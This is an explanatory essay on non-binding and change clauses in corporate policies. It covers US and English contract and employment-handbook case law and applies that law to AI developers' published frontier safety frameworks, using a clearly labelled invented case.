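# Disclaimers of legal bindingness in corporate policy documents and their effect

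## What a non-binding clause says and what it is meant to prevent

A non-binding clause is wording in a company's policy that denies or limits the policy's legal force. US employers were already putting such clauses in benefit plans in the 1920s. Today they also appear in staff handbooks, codes of conduct, and the safety frameworks that AI developers publish to explain how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. A typical clause is a sentence or two on the last page, stating that the document is not a contract and that the company may change it. Its effect depends on who complains and under which law. A clause that defeats an employee's contract claim may not defeat a customer's claim that the company misled them.

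The wording comes in three kinds. A no-obligation clause states that the document is not a contract, or that it creates no duties or rights: "This policy is not a contract and gives no one any legal rights." A change clause reserves the company's right to alter or withdraw the policy: "We may amend or withdraw this policy at any time, without notice." A status clause describes the document as voluntary, informational, a living document or a set of goals: "This is a living document that sets out our current aims." Only the no-obligation clause explicitly mentions legal effect. A change clause can appear in a binding contract, and a status clause leaves the reader to infer the legal effect of a word like "aims".

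Companies usually combine a denial that the document is a contract with a reserved right to change or withdraw its terms. *The Freedom Not to Contract* (Holmes, 1986), a study of how US courts treat these clauses, reproduces a certificate that the Eagle Lock Company issued to an employee in 1923, promising a payment to the employee's beneficiary on the employee's death. The company called the plan "voluntary", added that it "constitutes no contract with any Employee or any beneficiary", and kept the right to stop the benefits at any time. General Motors used similar language on the last page of an employee handbook that reached the Michigan courts in the 1970s. The page presented the contents "as a matter of information only", reserved the right to change or revoke every policy with or without notice, and denied any intention to create a contract.

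A company may disclaim a promise it publishes because it wants the advantages of making the promise without being legally bound by it. Holmes observes that pensions and death benefits improve employees' performance, loyalty and goodwill, and employers wanted those gains while describing the benefits as gifts. An AI developer may likewise want its safety framework to earn the trust of customers, staff and governments without giving any of them grounds to sue.

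### An invented case

The following facts are invented. They are simple enough to test against each area of law in turn.

- **1 March.** An AI developer publishes a safety framework. In it the developer states that it will not release a model above capability threshold X without safeguard Y, and that it will not punish staff who report breaches of the framework. On the last page it adds that the document creates no obligations and may change at any time. The developer's sales page carries the sentence "We never release a model before it meets our safety framework." The product has 40,000 subscribers, who pay $20 a month each, or $800,000 a month in all.
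- **1 June.** The developer releases a model above threshold X without safeguard Y.
- **2 June.** An employee reports this as a breach of the framework.
- **10 June.** The developer deletes both promises from the framework.
- **20 June.** The developer dismisses the employee.

The last page of the framework contains a no-obligation clause and a change clause, but no status clause. The sentence on the sales page has no disclaimer. The order of events also matters, because the release and the employee's report came while the two promises were still in the published text, and the dismissal came after the developer had removed them.

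### How a promise becomes a contract

US lawyers usually begin with the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners. Courts often follow it, although it is not a statute. It defines a contract as a promise for which the law provides a remedy if the promise is broken. Under the definition of a promise reprinted in CALI's *What is a Promise?*, a chapter of a free online casebook, a remark about the future is a promise only if the speaker shows an intention to act in a specified way so as to "justify a promisee in understanding that a commitment has been made".

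Most enforceable promises are part of a bargain, and a bargain begins with an offer. Under the Restatement's test, given in Open Casebook's *Formation*, another online teaching text, a speaker makes an offer by showing willingness to enter a bargain in a way that justifies the other person in thinking that their assent will conclude it. That assent is called acceptance, and it does not require a signature or even words. CALI's *Acceptance* explains that an offer may invite someone to accept by performing an act.

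The remaining element is consideration, which is what the promisor seeks and receives in exchange for the promise. The standard teaching example is *Hamer v. Sidway*, decided in New York in 1891 and reprinted in Open Casebook's *Grounds for Enforcing Promises*. An uncle promised his nephew $5,000 if he gave up drinking, tobacco, swearing and playing cards or billiards for money until he turned 21. The nephew did, but the uncle's executor argued that he had given nothing in return for the money because abstaining had only benefited him. The court held that the nephew had provided consideration by giving up, at his uncle's request, something he was legally free to do.

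The people in the invented case differ in how easily they could prove these elements. The employee can argue that the developer offered protection from punishment to get work and candid reports, and that the employee accepted by staying in the job and reporting. A subscriber has paid, but has to show that the framework was part of what the $20 bought. A member of the public who merely read the framework has given nothing in exchange for it, and would have trouble proving a bargain even without the disclaimer on the last page.

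### What a reasonable reader would take the words to mean

To decide whether a company made a promise, courts apply an objective test. They ask what a reasonable person in the reader's position would have taken the words to mean, not what the company's executives had in mind. The 1907 Missouri case *Embry v. Hargadine, McKittrick Dry Goods*, which Open Casebook reprints, applied this test to a conversation between an employee and his company's president. Embry's one-year contract had run out. By his account, he said he would quit immediately unless he got another year, and the president replied, "Go ahead, you're all right," and told him not to worry. The company dismissed him a little over two months later, and the president denied having agreed to anything. The trial judge told the jurors they had to find that both men intended to make a contract. The appeal court held that this was wrong.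 If the conversation went as Embry described, it was enough that a reasonable man would have taken the reply as agreement and that Embry did so, whatever the president intended.

Judge Learned Hand illustrated the rule in 1911, in a passage that Holmes quotes, by saying that even if twenty bishops proved that a party privately meant something else, the court would still hold that party to the usual meaning of the words. The test also requires the person relying on the promise to honestly believe that the other side meant to commit itself. An employee who privately regarded the framework as public relations would therefore have a weaker case than one who believed it was a real commitment.

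An internal email showing that management never regarded the framework as binding does not help the developer if no reader could have known of it. The disclaimer on the last page can help, because it is in the document the reader was given. How much it counts depends on whether a reasonable reader would have noticed it and understood it to cancel the specific assurances on the earlier pages.

### Intention to be legally bound

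If the developer had published the framework without a non-binding clause, and nobody involved had thought about lawsuits, a contract could still have formed under United States law. Under section 21 of the Restatement, the parties need not intend, or even appear to intend, that their promises be legally binding. Klass (2009), in *Intent to Contract*, relays the Restatement's illustration, in which one person orally agrees to sell another a book for $5. Both wrongly believe that such an agreement is binding only in writing, but they have still made a contract.

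The second half of section 21 is the legal basis of the no-obligation clause. If a party shows an intention that a promise "shall not affect legal relations", that "may prevent the formation of a contract". Klass analyses this as a default rule, under which an otherwise complete bargain is enforceable unless a party makes plain that it does not want enforcement. A US company that wants to publish commitments without taking on legal duties therefore has good reason to say so in writing, since it may otherwise form a contract.

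The word "may" in section 21 matters. In the official comment, which Holmes quotes, the drafters accept that courts will generally respect such a term, but list ways its meaning can be uncertain. It may mean that the parties never reached a bargain, that a particular statement was not a promise, or that one side can revoke a promise in some circumstances but not in others. When only one party wrote the document, as is nearly always true of a corporate policy, the drafters warn of misrepresentation and overreaching, and suggest reading the term against that party.

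English law starts from the opposite rule, that a contract requires an intention to create legal relations. Courts trace this requirement to a 1919 case about a husband's promise of a monthly allowance to his wife. In business the two systems mostly reach the same result because, as Klass explains, English judges presume that commercial parties intend their agreements to bind. A party who denies that intention must prove it was absent, and vague words are not enough. In *Edwards v. Skyways* (1964) an employer had promised a dismissed employee an "ex gratia" payment, meaning one made as a favour, and the court held that the phrase did not show an intention to escape legal liability. Much like a status clause, "ex gratia" describes the spirit of the payment without stating its legal effect.

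*Rose and Frank v. Crompton* is the leading English case in which the wording did succeed. Rose and Frank distributed Crompton's paper in the United States. In 1913 the companies signed a document about their future dealings. They wrote into it that it was not a "formal or legal agreement", that the courts would have no jurisdiction over it, and that they pledged themselves to it in honour only. Crompton later refused to fill some orders, and Rose and Frank sued. The trial judge disregarded the clause because it contradicted the rest of the document and because he thought it contrary to public policy. The Court of Appeal reversed him on that point. Lord Justice Atkin saw nothing absurd in business people choosing to rest their dealings on honour or self-interest. The House of Lords, in a decision reported in 1925, agreed that the 1913 document was not a contract.

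Two features of the case limit how far a company can rely on it. First, both sides were businesses and both signed the clause, whereas a developer writes its safety framework alone and its employees and customers do not sign it. Second, the clause protected only the document that contained it. The House of Lords held that the individual orders Crompton had accepted were binding contracts of sale, even though they fell under a non-binding arrangement. By the same reasoning, a disclaimer in a safety framework does not make a subscription or an employment contract non-binding.

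A person without a bargain has one other possible claim, promissory estoppel. A court can enforce a promise if the company should have expected someone to rely on it, that person did rely on it and was harmed as a result, and refusing any remedy would be unjust. The clause is aimed at this claim as well. Holmes writes that its presumable purpose is to negate the promise, leaving the reader nothing to rely on, reasonably or unreasonably. Holmes also suggests that a disclaimer may work more crudely, by frightening people out of suing, however a court would treat it.

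### Three things one sentence can convey

A reader can read the sentence "We do not release models above threshold X without safeguard Y" as at once a claim about current practice, a statement of intention and a promise, and each fails in a different way.

The sentence can be read as a claim about the company's present practice. That claim is true or false on the day someone reads it, like a statement about the number of people on the payroll. If the company has already released such a model without the safeguard, the claim is false, whether or not anyone ever promised anything.

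A statement of intention reports a plan, and it is false if the speaker doesn't have that plan when making the statement. If the developer in the invented case meant on 1 March to keep to threshold X and changed its mind in May, its statement was true when it made it. If it had already scheduled the June release without safeguard Y by 1 March, the statement was false from the start.

A promise commits the company to act in a certain way even if its plans change. The developer broke this promise on 1 June, however sincere it had been in March.

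A no-obligation clause denies only that the company is making a promise. "This document creates no obligations" is about legal duties, so it does not contradict the company's claims that it tests its models and plans to go on doing so. Klass distinguishes between intending to do something later and intending one's present words to have legal effect. A company can fully intend to keep a safeguard in place and also intend that nobody should be able to sue over it. The clause expresses only the second intention. Even its denial of a promise may be narrower than it looks, since Rose & Frank and Crompton did make promises to each other and excluded only enforcement in court.

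A change clause also concerns the future. It means that the policy may be different later, but it does not imply that the description of current practice is wrong. It mainly affects the promise, because a company that keeps an unlimited right to withdraw its words may have made only an illusory promise, one that leaves it free to do nothing.

For this reason the same clause can succeed in one area of law and fail in another. A contract claim depends on what the company promised, so wording that removes the promise can end the claim. Deception law, which protects consumers from misleading statements, is concerned with what the company led readers to believe. The test is the net impression, the message that a communication as a whole leaves with a reasonable consumer. The statement on the developer's sales page, "We never release a model before it meets our safety framework", contains no "will"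 or "promise", and a contract lawyer might find little in it to enforce. But as a description of what the developer does, it became false on 1 June and remained false for as long as the developer left it on the page.

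## The clauses in AI safety frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* do not contain a no-obligation clause, which states that the document is not a contract or that it gives no one legal rights. General Motors included such a clause in its handbook, and the invented developer includes one on the last page of its document. All four frameworks contain change clauses, and Anthropic's also contains status clauses.

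The finding covers only four documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies. The other eight are Amazon, xAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic. OpenAI also has an earlier document, the Preparedness Framework, which it still uses alongside the new one. Anyone who needs to know whether a particular policy contains an express denial has to search that policy.

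### How to find and classify a clause

Developers often replace these documents, so it helps to check the version first. METR's list has version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 of Google's, and Meta's under its old title, *Frontier AI Framework*. All three companies have since published newer texts, and Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In the invented case, the relevant text is the one on the website on 1 and 2 June, so a copy downloaded after 10 June is the wrong version.

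Searching for "binding", "contract", "obligation" and "rights" will usually find a no-obligation clause if there is one. Searching for "may change", "subject to change", "update" and "evolve" finds change clauses. The wording of status clauses varies more, but "voluntary", "living", "goals" and "commit" will find most of them. AI developers tend to put their main clause in the opening pages, often in a paragraph about how new the science is.

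Many of the search hits are false positives. In Anthropic's policy, "obligations" appears in passages on employees' non-disparagement agreements and on outside reviewers' confidentiality duties. In Google's framework, "for informational purposes only" appears in a footnote quoting the research institute RAND on its own security benchmarks, so it is not a clause about the framework's status. Anthropic used the word "non-binding" in October 2024 on the web page where it logs revisions, but it was describing its plans for future safeguards. The same entry refers to the policy's "requirements".

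A clause may cover the whole document, one chapter, or a single list of goals, so the reader has to check its scope as well as its wording. OpenAI, for example, calls most of its risk levels for loss of control over a model "exploratory" and warns that they may change substantially, but that warning does not cover its levels for biological weapons.

The opening paragraphs of Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) also announce revisions. The table shows their wording alongside that of the first four. "FGF" is OpenAI's abbreviation for its governance framework.

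| Developer, version and date | Wording | Kind of clause | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | "our voluntary framework"; "a living document" | Status, whole policy | Introduction, p. 3 |
| Anthropic, same version | "not hard commitments but rather public goals" | Status, roadmap goals only | Introduction, p. 3 |
| Anthropic, same version | "subject to change" | Change, roadmap only | Section 2, p. 11 |
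| OpenAI, governance framework, 28 May 2026 | "we will update this FGF as our processes and regulatory requirements change" | Change | Section 1, p. 2 |
| Google, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | "We may change our approach over time" | Change | Overview, p. 2 |
| Meta, version 2, 7 April 2026 | "update it as appropriate" | Change | Section 1.1, p. 3 |
| Amazon | "a living document and will be updated" | Status and change | Introduction |
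| xAI, 30 December 2025 | "continuously review and adjust" | Change | First paragraph |

xAI has since issued a new edition, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective 30 June 2026. It introduces that edition as an outline of its "approach to policies" for reducing significant risks, which is a description of the document and says nothing about its legal force.

### What the wording leaves open

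"Voluntary" can mean that no law made the company adopt the policy, or that the company is free to depart from it. Only the second meaning would help a company resist a claim, and the word alone does not establish that meaning, since people also enter contracts voluntarily. The similar phrase "ex gratia" did not protect the employer in *Edwards v. Skyways*.

The change clauses are milder than the one in the invented case. None of the first four developers reserves a right to withdraw its framework or to change it without notice. Most also give reasons for future changes. Google cites what it expects to learn about its models' capabilities, and Amazon cites evolving capabilities and advances in the science of testing. On a strict reading, those reasons would not cover a company that deleted a safeguard because it had already released a model without it.

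The stated reasons for updating are loose, though. OpenAI says it will update the document as its "processes" change, which it controls. Meta will update "as appropriate, including as needed" to reflect new technology and understanding, so its list of reasons is open-ended. The hypothetical developer, which deleted its promises nine days after breaking one, could probably justify the deletion under either wording.

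A change clause also leaves the existing text in place until the company changes it, and does not permit the company to ignore that text in the meantime. Google and Meta both undertake to assess whether they have kept to their frameworks, as well as whether the frameworks are still adequate.

Without a no-obligation clause, a developer lacks its simplest defence to a contract claim. It has to rely instead on the document's tone, on words like "voluntary", and on the fact that the document addressed the public at large. Those arguments may well succeed, and anyone who sued would still have to prove a bargain.

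Some developers also connect their frameworks to a statute. OpenAI states that its governance framework is its framework for the purposes of SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and xAI stated in December 2025 that its framework complied with the Act. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so the "voluntary" label does not mean that the company has no legal duties on the same subject.

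### Anthropic's version 3.4

Anthropic's policy is the hardest of the four to classify because it contains several kinds of statement, which vary in strength. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by calling the whole policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.4 opens with the phrase "voluntary framework" and then separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

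The industry recommendations are the weakest part. Under them, any developer whose models reach certain capabilities should make a strong argument that those models will not contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". This statement is narrower than a no-obligation clause because it covers only one column of one table and does not mention the law. But it may be more effective within that column, because Anthropic is denying the commitment itself, and a reader who has seen the statement can hardly claim to have understood the recommendations as promises.

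A neighbouring column, headed "our plan as a company", sets out Anthropic's own plans. In the introduction, Anthropic describes such plans as things it expects to achieve whatever its competitors do, but in a footnote to the heading it writes that the column "summarizes commitments" from elsewhere in the policy. The wording of the entries also varies between promise and forecast. For models that could help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic writes that it "will maintain or improve on" its existing protections, and that the specifics may change but the measures will stay at least as robust. In the next paragraph, it writes that it expects to keep meeting the industry standard for such models but "cannot make guarantees", because attackers adapt.

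The goals that are "not hard commitments" belong to the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate document of planned improvements in security, alignment and other areas. For models that could automate AI research, the policy's table uses "We will" before a list of projects, including ambitious security research that Anthropic calls "moonshot R&D". The roadmap also contained a goal to launch these projects. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had launched them and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Someone who reads only the table could take "We will complete" as a firm commitment, although the introduction shows that Anthropic treats at least part of this work as a goal it may revise.

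Anthropic's statements about disclosure are firmer than those flexible goals. It says it will keep a roadmap, report whether it met the goals, and publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. When a risk report describes a safeguard, the company will either keep its practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy departures. Anthropic remains free to drop the safeguard, but the statement is not an illusory promise, because either option requires the company to do something.

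The strongest language is in the governance section, which begins "We commit to the following governance measures". Anthropic commits to investigating staff reports that it has breached the policy, protecting the people who make them from retaliation, and not using non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. It also commits to having an outside party check, about once a year, whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Most of these commitments name a specific act, so a breach would be fairly easy to identify.

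Even these commitments can change. Until July 2026, the policy required Anthropic to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. Under version 3.4, it must share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, and the others receive a copy with minimal redactions. The company recorded the change and explained that some information had become too sensitive to circulate so widely.

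An appendix adds commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The wording is firm, but Anthropic itself judges when the duty begins and ends.

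If the invented developer had copied this structure, its promise not to punish staff would be a governance commitment. Its promise about threshold X and safeguard Y would be in a different part of the document, probably as a qualified plan or recommendation, so the release on 1 June would be harder to call a breach.

### Firm sentences in the same documents

The other developers also make unqualified statements a few pages away from their change clauses. OpenAI writes that if a model's remaining risk is above acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented". Google writes that external releases of models that have reached its misuse thresholds "take place only after" an internal governance body has found the remaining risk acceptable. Meta is the most direct, writing that if tests show a model has crossed its high-risk threshold for chemical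 and biological weapons, "we will not deploy the model externally unless we have strong additional evidence" that the safeguards bring the risk back down.

Amazon's firm version appears in a report to the OECD, where the company states that it evaluates its Nova models against the thresholds in its framework and implements "appropriate safeguards before deploying any model that reaches these thresholds". The sentence is in the present tense, like OpenAI's and Google's. All three can be read as claims about current practice, and a change clause does not affect such claims.

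The wording of these sentences limits them most. OpenAI and Google release a model when the risk is "acceptable", and each company decides what is acceptable. Google's criteria allow it to consider whether rival models with similar capabilities have weaker protections, in which case its own release would add little risk. Google recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, but may also proceed if it judges another level adequate. To show a breach, a critic would have to prove that Google never made the judgement or did not make it honestly, not just that the judgement was wrong.

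The invented promise is different because it names a threshold and a safeguard, so anyone can see whether the developer kept it. Meta's framework comes closest to this. Meta gives a model sets of simple hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. If the model reaches a 75% success rate in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and will not go ahead with that deployment until it has run harder tests. An outsider with the test results could check whether Meta followed this rule. Meta is less firm about its criteria for releasing a model with dangerous biological knowledge. These include refusing or safely answering at least 80% of the prompts on one test, but Meta calls that figure an "illustrative example" and says it may update its tests over time.

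Firm wording also tends to reach more readers than the qualifications do. The opening of Google's framework describes it as a set of protocols that "aims to address severe risks", whereas the public web page on which Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, presents the framework describes protocols that "ensure our most advanced AI models remain reliable". The page does say that Google will continue to develop the framework, but a visitor who reads only that page will not see the language about acceptable risk. The invented developer's sales page differs from its framework in the same way.

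### Who may change the text, and when readers find out

| Developer | Who decides | When the new text appears | Record of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | On or before the effective date | Change log in the policy |
| OpenAI | Any of several senior officials or bodies may propose; the legal department oversees; material updates go to two board-level bodies | Within 30 days of a material update | Changelog with reasons |
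| Google | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the update | No deadline | List of versions, with a summary of the latest changes |
| Meta | The Director of Alignment and Risk and the Chief AI Officer confirm the update | "Timely", with no number of days | Change log with reasons |

Anthropic's procedure has the clearest check on management. Neither the chief executive nor the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, can change it without the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust shares in overseeing the company. OpenAI presents material updates to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", a phrase that does not clearly give either of them a veto. At Meta, the two officials who confirm a new version also decide whether a model is ready for release, so they can approve a launch and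 confirm a change to a rule that stands in its way.

None of the four commits to advance notice. Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, and OpenAI may do so up to 30 days afterwards. The invented developer deleted its promises on 10 June. If the deletion took effect that day, a rule like Anthropic's would require the developer to have the new text online by then, with the deletion in the change log. A rule like OpenAI's would let it leave the old text on its website until 10 July, so the employee, dismissed on 20 June, might have spent ten days relying on a protection the company had already removed. OpenAI's deadline also applies only to "material" updates, a word the framework does not define, although deleting a ban on retaliation would be hard to call minor.

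The procedure for changing a commitment can also depend on which document contains it. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy, but the policy doesn't require board approval for changes to the roadmap. Anthropic shares the roadmap with the board and the trust, keeps old versions online and describes changes in its risk reports. If Anthropic moved a safeguard from the policy to the roadmap, it could later revise that safeguard without a board vote.

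Change logs are the most useful part of these procedures for outside readers because they show what companies have changed under the change clause. According to its April 2026 log, Meta changed the measure for its critical threshold from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the one for its high threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Anthropic keeps its earlier versions online and, for most revisions, adds a marked-up copy showing each deleted sentence. In a dispute like the invented one, such a copy would show that the promise not to punish staff was still in force when the employee made the report.

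## Whether a disclaimer defeats an employee's contract claim

A disclaimer can defeat an employee's contract claim in the United States, but it can fail if employees could easily miss it, if they could not understand it, or if their managers told them something different. Most of the law comes from disputes over staff handbooks. Courts began enforcing handbooks as contracts around 1980, employers responded by adding disclaimers, and judges have since had to decide which disclaimers work.

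### How handbooks became enforceable

The main obstacle for employees was at-will employment, the default rule that either side may end a job at any time for any lawful reason. The rule owes much to Horace Gay Wood, a nineteenth-century treatise writer. Wood wrote that a hiring for no stated period was presumptively at will, and that a worker who claimed otherwise had to prove it. His authority for this was weak, and one of the four American cases he cited, a Michigan decision, let a jury find that such a hiring was for at least a year.

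The Michigan Supreme Court's *Toussaint v Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Michigan* (1980) retraces that history and treats the rule as only a presumption about what the two sides intended. Blue Cross hired Charles Toussaint in 1967. He testified that he asked about job security and was told he would stay "as long as I did my job". The company also gave him a manual stating its policy of releasing employees "for just cause only", after warnings and other steps. Five years later Blue Cross forced him out without completing all of those steps. A jury awarded him about $73,000, and the Supreme Court reinstated the verdict by four votes to three.

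The majority held that the manual could bind Blue Cross even though neither side had signed it and the company could amend it without notice. It reasoned that an employer that publishes such policies gains "an orderly, cooperative and loyal work force" and, having sought that benefit, may not treat its promise as illusory. Justice Ryan, writing for the three dissenters, answered that a company cannot make a contract by "inadvertence and inattention". He wrote that the manual was a guide for supervisors, and that the only direct evidence that it was part of Toussaint's contract was that Toussaint had received it and "felt" that it was.

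According to the Michigan Bar Journal's *Toussaint v Blue Cross* (2009), Michigan was the first state to adopt this principle. The New Jersey Supreme Court followed in *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche, Inc* (1985), although it acknowledged that most decisions in other states still went the other way. Hoffmann-La Roche had dismissed Richard Woolley, an engineer, without following the procedures in its personnel manual, and argued that the manual merely expressed its "philosophy". The court thought employees would read it differently: "As every employee knows, when superiors tell you 'it's company policy,' they mean business." It held that employees accept the offer in such a manual by continuing to work when they are free to leave, and that this work is also the consideration for the employer's promise.

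The requirements appear most compactly in the Illinois Supreme Court's *Duldulao v. Saint Mary of Nazareth Hosp. Center* (1987). Under that decision a handbook creates a contract if three conditions hold:

1. The policy contains a promise clear enough for an employee reasonably to believe that the employer has made an offer.
2. The employer distributes the policy so that the employee knows what is in it and reasonably takes it as an offer.
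3. The employee accepts by starting or continuing to work after learning of it.

A hospital dismissed its employee Nora Duldulao in December 1981, effective at the end of the day. Its handbook promised permanent employees "proper notice and investigation", but the hospital argued that a recent transfer had made her probationary again. The court held that the termination rules protected everyone who had completed the probationary period after their first hiring (Illinois Issues, 1987).

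Judges told employers how to avoid these results. The Michigan Supreme Court pointed out that Blue Cross could have required applicants to acknowledge that they served at the company's will, and the New Jersey Supreme Court described the contents of an effective disclaimer. Employers followed this advice. After litigation over an earlier handbook, Mobil Coal, a Wyoming mine operator, issued a revised one in which the most significant change was a statement that the handbook was not an employment contract.

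Courts differ in the factors they consider when assessing a disclaimer. Across the cases, those factors are whether the employer made a definite promise, whether the disclaimer was conspicuous, understandable to a non-lawyer, and received by the employee, and whether anything else the employer wrote or did contradicted the disclaimer.

### A definite promise

An employer does not need a disclaimer to defeat a contract claim if it has promised nothing definite. Lexplug's *Brown v. R.R. Donnelly & Sons Co* summarizes an Illinois appeal over a handbook in which the company called it "Company practice to base all separations on verified facts" and offered employees a "square deal". The court found this too vague to change an employee's at-will status. In a 1988 Washington case, Chevron had written that "consideration should be given" to certain factors when choosing whom to lay off, and the employee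 lost for the same reason.

The employee did better in the Washington Supreme Court's *Swanson v. Liquid Air Corporation* (1992). Liquid Air, an industrial gas company, had listed a few offences that justified immediate dismissal and had written that in all other cases of misconduct "at least one warning, shall be given". The court compared this with Chevron's wording, which only described how managers should approach a decision. It found Liquid Air's commitment to a particular step specific enough to enforce if the jury decided it was part of the employment contract.

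Many AI safety frameworks contain present-tense sentences similar to the Donnelley wording, so an employee who based a contract claim on such a sentence would face the same objection.

### A conspicuous disclaimer

A disclaimer is conspicuous if a reasonable person whom it affects "ought to have noticed it". The New Jersey Supreme Court borrowed this definition in *Nicosia v. Wakefern Food Corp* (1994) from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales and other business dealings that the states have adopted.

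Wakefern dismissed Anthony Nicosia, a warehouse supervisor with more than 18 years' service, for mishandling merchandise after thefts from the warehouse, though it did not accuse him of stealing. He sued because the company had not gone through the warnings described in its manual, under which "[a]ll steps must be completed in order to discharge for cause". Wakefern pointed to a disclaimer in the first paragraph of the manual's first page. The court held that the disclaimer was not prominent, because nothing about its type or layout made an employee likely to notice it, and upheld the jury's verdict for Nicosia.

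The disclaimer in Mobil Coal's revised handbook failed in much the same way. The company had put it in the middle of a long paragraph headed "WELCOME", between an explanation of the handbook's purpose and an invitation to ask questions. In *McDonald v. Mobil Coal Producing, Inc.* (1991), a majority of the Wyoming Supreme Court noted that the disclaimer was not set off by a border, capitals or larger print, and held that it did not bind Craig McDonald, a dismissed technician. A South Carolina appeal court reached the same result in 1993 on an employer's disclaimer under the same heading.

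Putting a disclaimer on the first page is not enough to make it conspicuous. The New Jersey Supreme Court listed features that can make a clause stand out, including bold type, capitals, italics, underlining, a border and a different colour, and held that none of them is essential. It also held that conspicuousness is a question for the judge, so either side can win this point early, without a jury, depending on how the page is designed.

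McDonald had also signed a job application which stated, under the words "READ CAREFULLY BEFORE SIGNING", that his employment was "terminable at the will of either party". The majority found this statement inconspicuous too, but almost all its reasons concerned the handbook. Its treatment of the application is the weakest part of the decision. Justice Thomas, dissenting, was "at a loss to understand what more" the company could have done, and an applicant who signed directly below those words would seem to have had a chance to notice them.

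### Wording that a non-lawyer understands

Some courts require a disclaimer to be clear as well as noticeable. Wakefern described its manual's terms as "not contractual" and "subject to change and interpretation at the sole discretion of the Company". The New Jersey Supreme Court called this "confusing legalese" and said that Nicosia, an employee, could not be expected to understand that the company was claiming the power to dismiss him without following the written procedures it had left in force.

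Even the disclaimer "this is not an employment contract" may be unclear. The Washington Supreme Court observed that an at-will employee does have an employment contract, which either side may end at any time. An employee might therefore read the disclaimer to mean only that the contract is in another document. Wyoming judges objected to Mobil's clause for a related reason. The company had not explained that it did not consider itself bound by the handbook, and in the same paragraph it had told McDonald that it intended to continue the handbook's policies.

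In New Jersey, a disclaimer should spell out what it means for employees. In *Woolley*, the New Jersey Supreme Court suggested a prominent statement that the employer promises nothing, may change working conditions without anyone's agreement, and keeps "the absolute power to fire anyone with or without good cause". Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury instruction, which is based on *Woolley*, jurors look for that message "in straightforward terms", although no particular words are required. Under a similar rule in an opinion on the website of the West Virginia Courts (2023), a disclaimer must be clear enough for employees to know that the handbook "provides them with no protection".

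Lawyers have adapted their drafting to these rules. In a sample handbook, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine writes "This handbook is not a contract of employment", then states that all employment is "at will" and explains that this means either side may end the relationship at any time, "with or without cause, and with or without notice". An employer that prints this in bold on the first page would have a strong answer to the objections that defeated Wakefern.

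Illinois judges have accepted less. In *Bennett v. Evanston Hospital*, decided by the state's Appellate Court, the hospital had expressly denied that its handbook was a contract and described it as a general account of its "present benefits, policies, and procedures". The court noted that nothing in the handbook required just cause for dismissal. It criticised the employee for relying on the handbook to prove a contract despite the hospital's denial, and it treated the claim as a legal conclusion unsupported by facts. The reasoning follows from *Duldulao*, because an employee who has read that there is no contract will struggle to show that they reasonably believed the employer was making an offer.

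### Whether the employee received it

Employers often put a promise in one document and the disclaimer in another. Liquid Air promised a warning in a four-page memorandum but put its disclaimer in a 200-page benefits manual, which it mailed to Swanson, a truck driver. No covering letter mentioned the disclaimer, and Swanson looked closely only at the manual's section on health and welfare benefits. The Washington Supreme Court held that a disclaimer counts only if the employer effectively communicates it, and left for trial whether Liquid Air had done so.

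Justice Dolliver, concurring in *Swanson*, agreed that the case should go to trial but objected to any rule requiring an employer to ensure that each employee personally knows of the disclaimer. Such a rule would burden a company with thousands of staff and reward people who do not read what their employer sends them.

New Jersey law favors employees less on whether they must have seen a disclaimer than on how it must be worded. Nicosia had seen only an eleven-page section on discipline, which contained no disclaimer, and the jury found that those pages were his contract. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that this was an error, because an employee who relies on part of a manual must accept all of it, including a disclaimer on a page he never saw. The error was harmless only because the disclaimer was defective, so Nicosia still won. New Jersey employees can likewise enforce a widely distributed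 manual without having read it. In Washington, by contrast, the *Chevron* employee's ignorance of the layoff policy hurt his claim, because he learned of it only after his dismissal and so could not have relied on it.

### Contradictory promises and conduct

A disclaimer that employees have read and understood may still fail if the employer later acts as though its promises are binding. *Swanson* involved unusually strong evidence of this. Liquid Air's drivers were unhappy about seniority and dispatching, so in February 1985 three company representatives travelled from its California headquarters to meet them. They spent two days on the memorandum, including at least four hours on the section about misconduct and warnings. By Swanson's account, the labour relations manager told the drivers that the company had written the memorandum for them because they had no union contract. When the drivers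 considered joining a union that August, the manager assured them that the company would keep to the rules and they would not need a union.

In February 1986 another employee pushed Swanson into some lockers, and Swanson restrained him with a choke hold. The company fired Swanson without first giving him a warning. It argued that its disclaimer preserved at-will employment whatever else it had promised, and the trial court dismissed his claim. The Washington Supreme Court sent the case to trial, holding that an employer's "inconsistent representations and conduct may negate or override a disclaimer".

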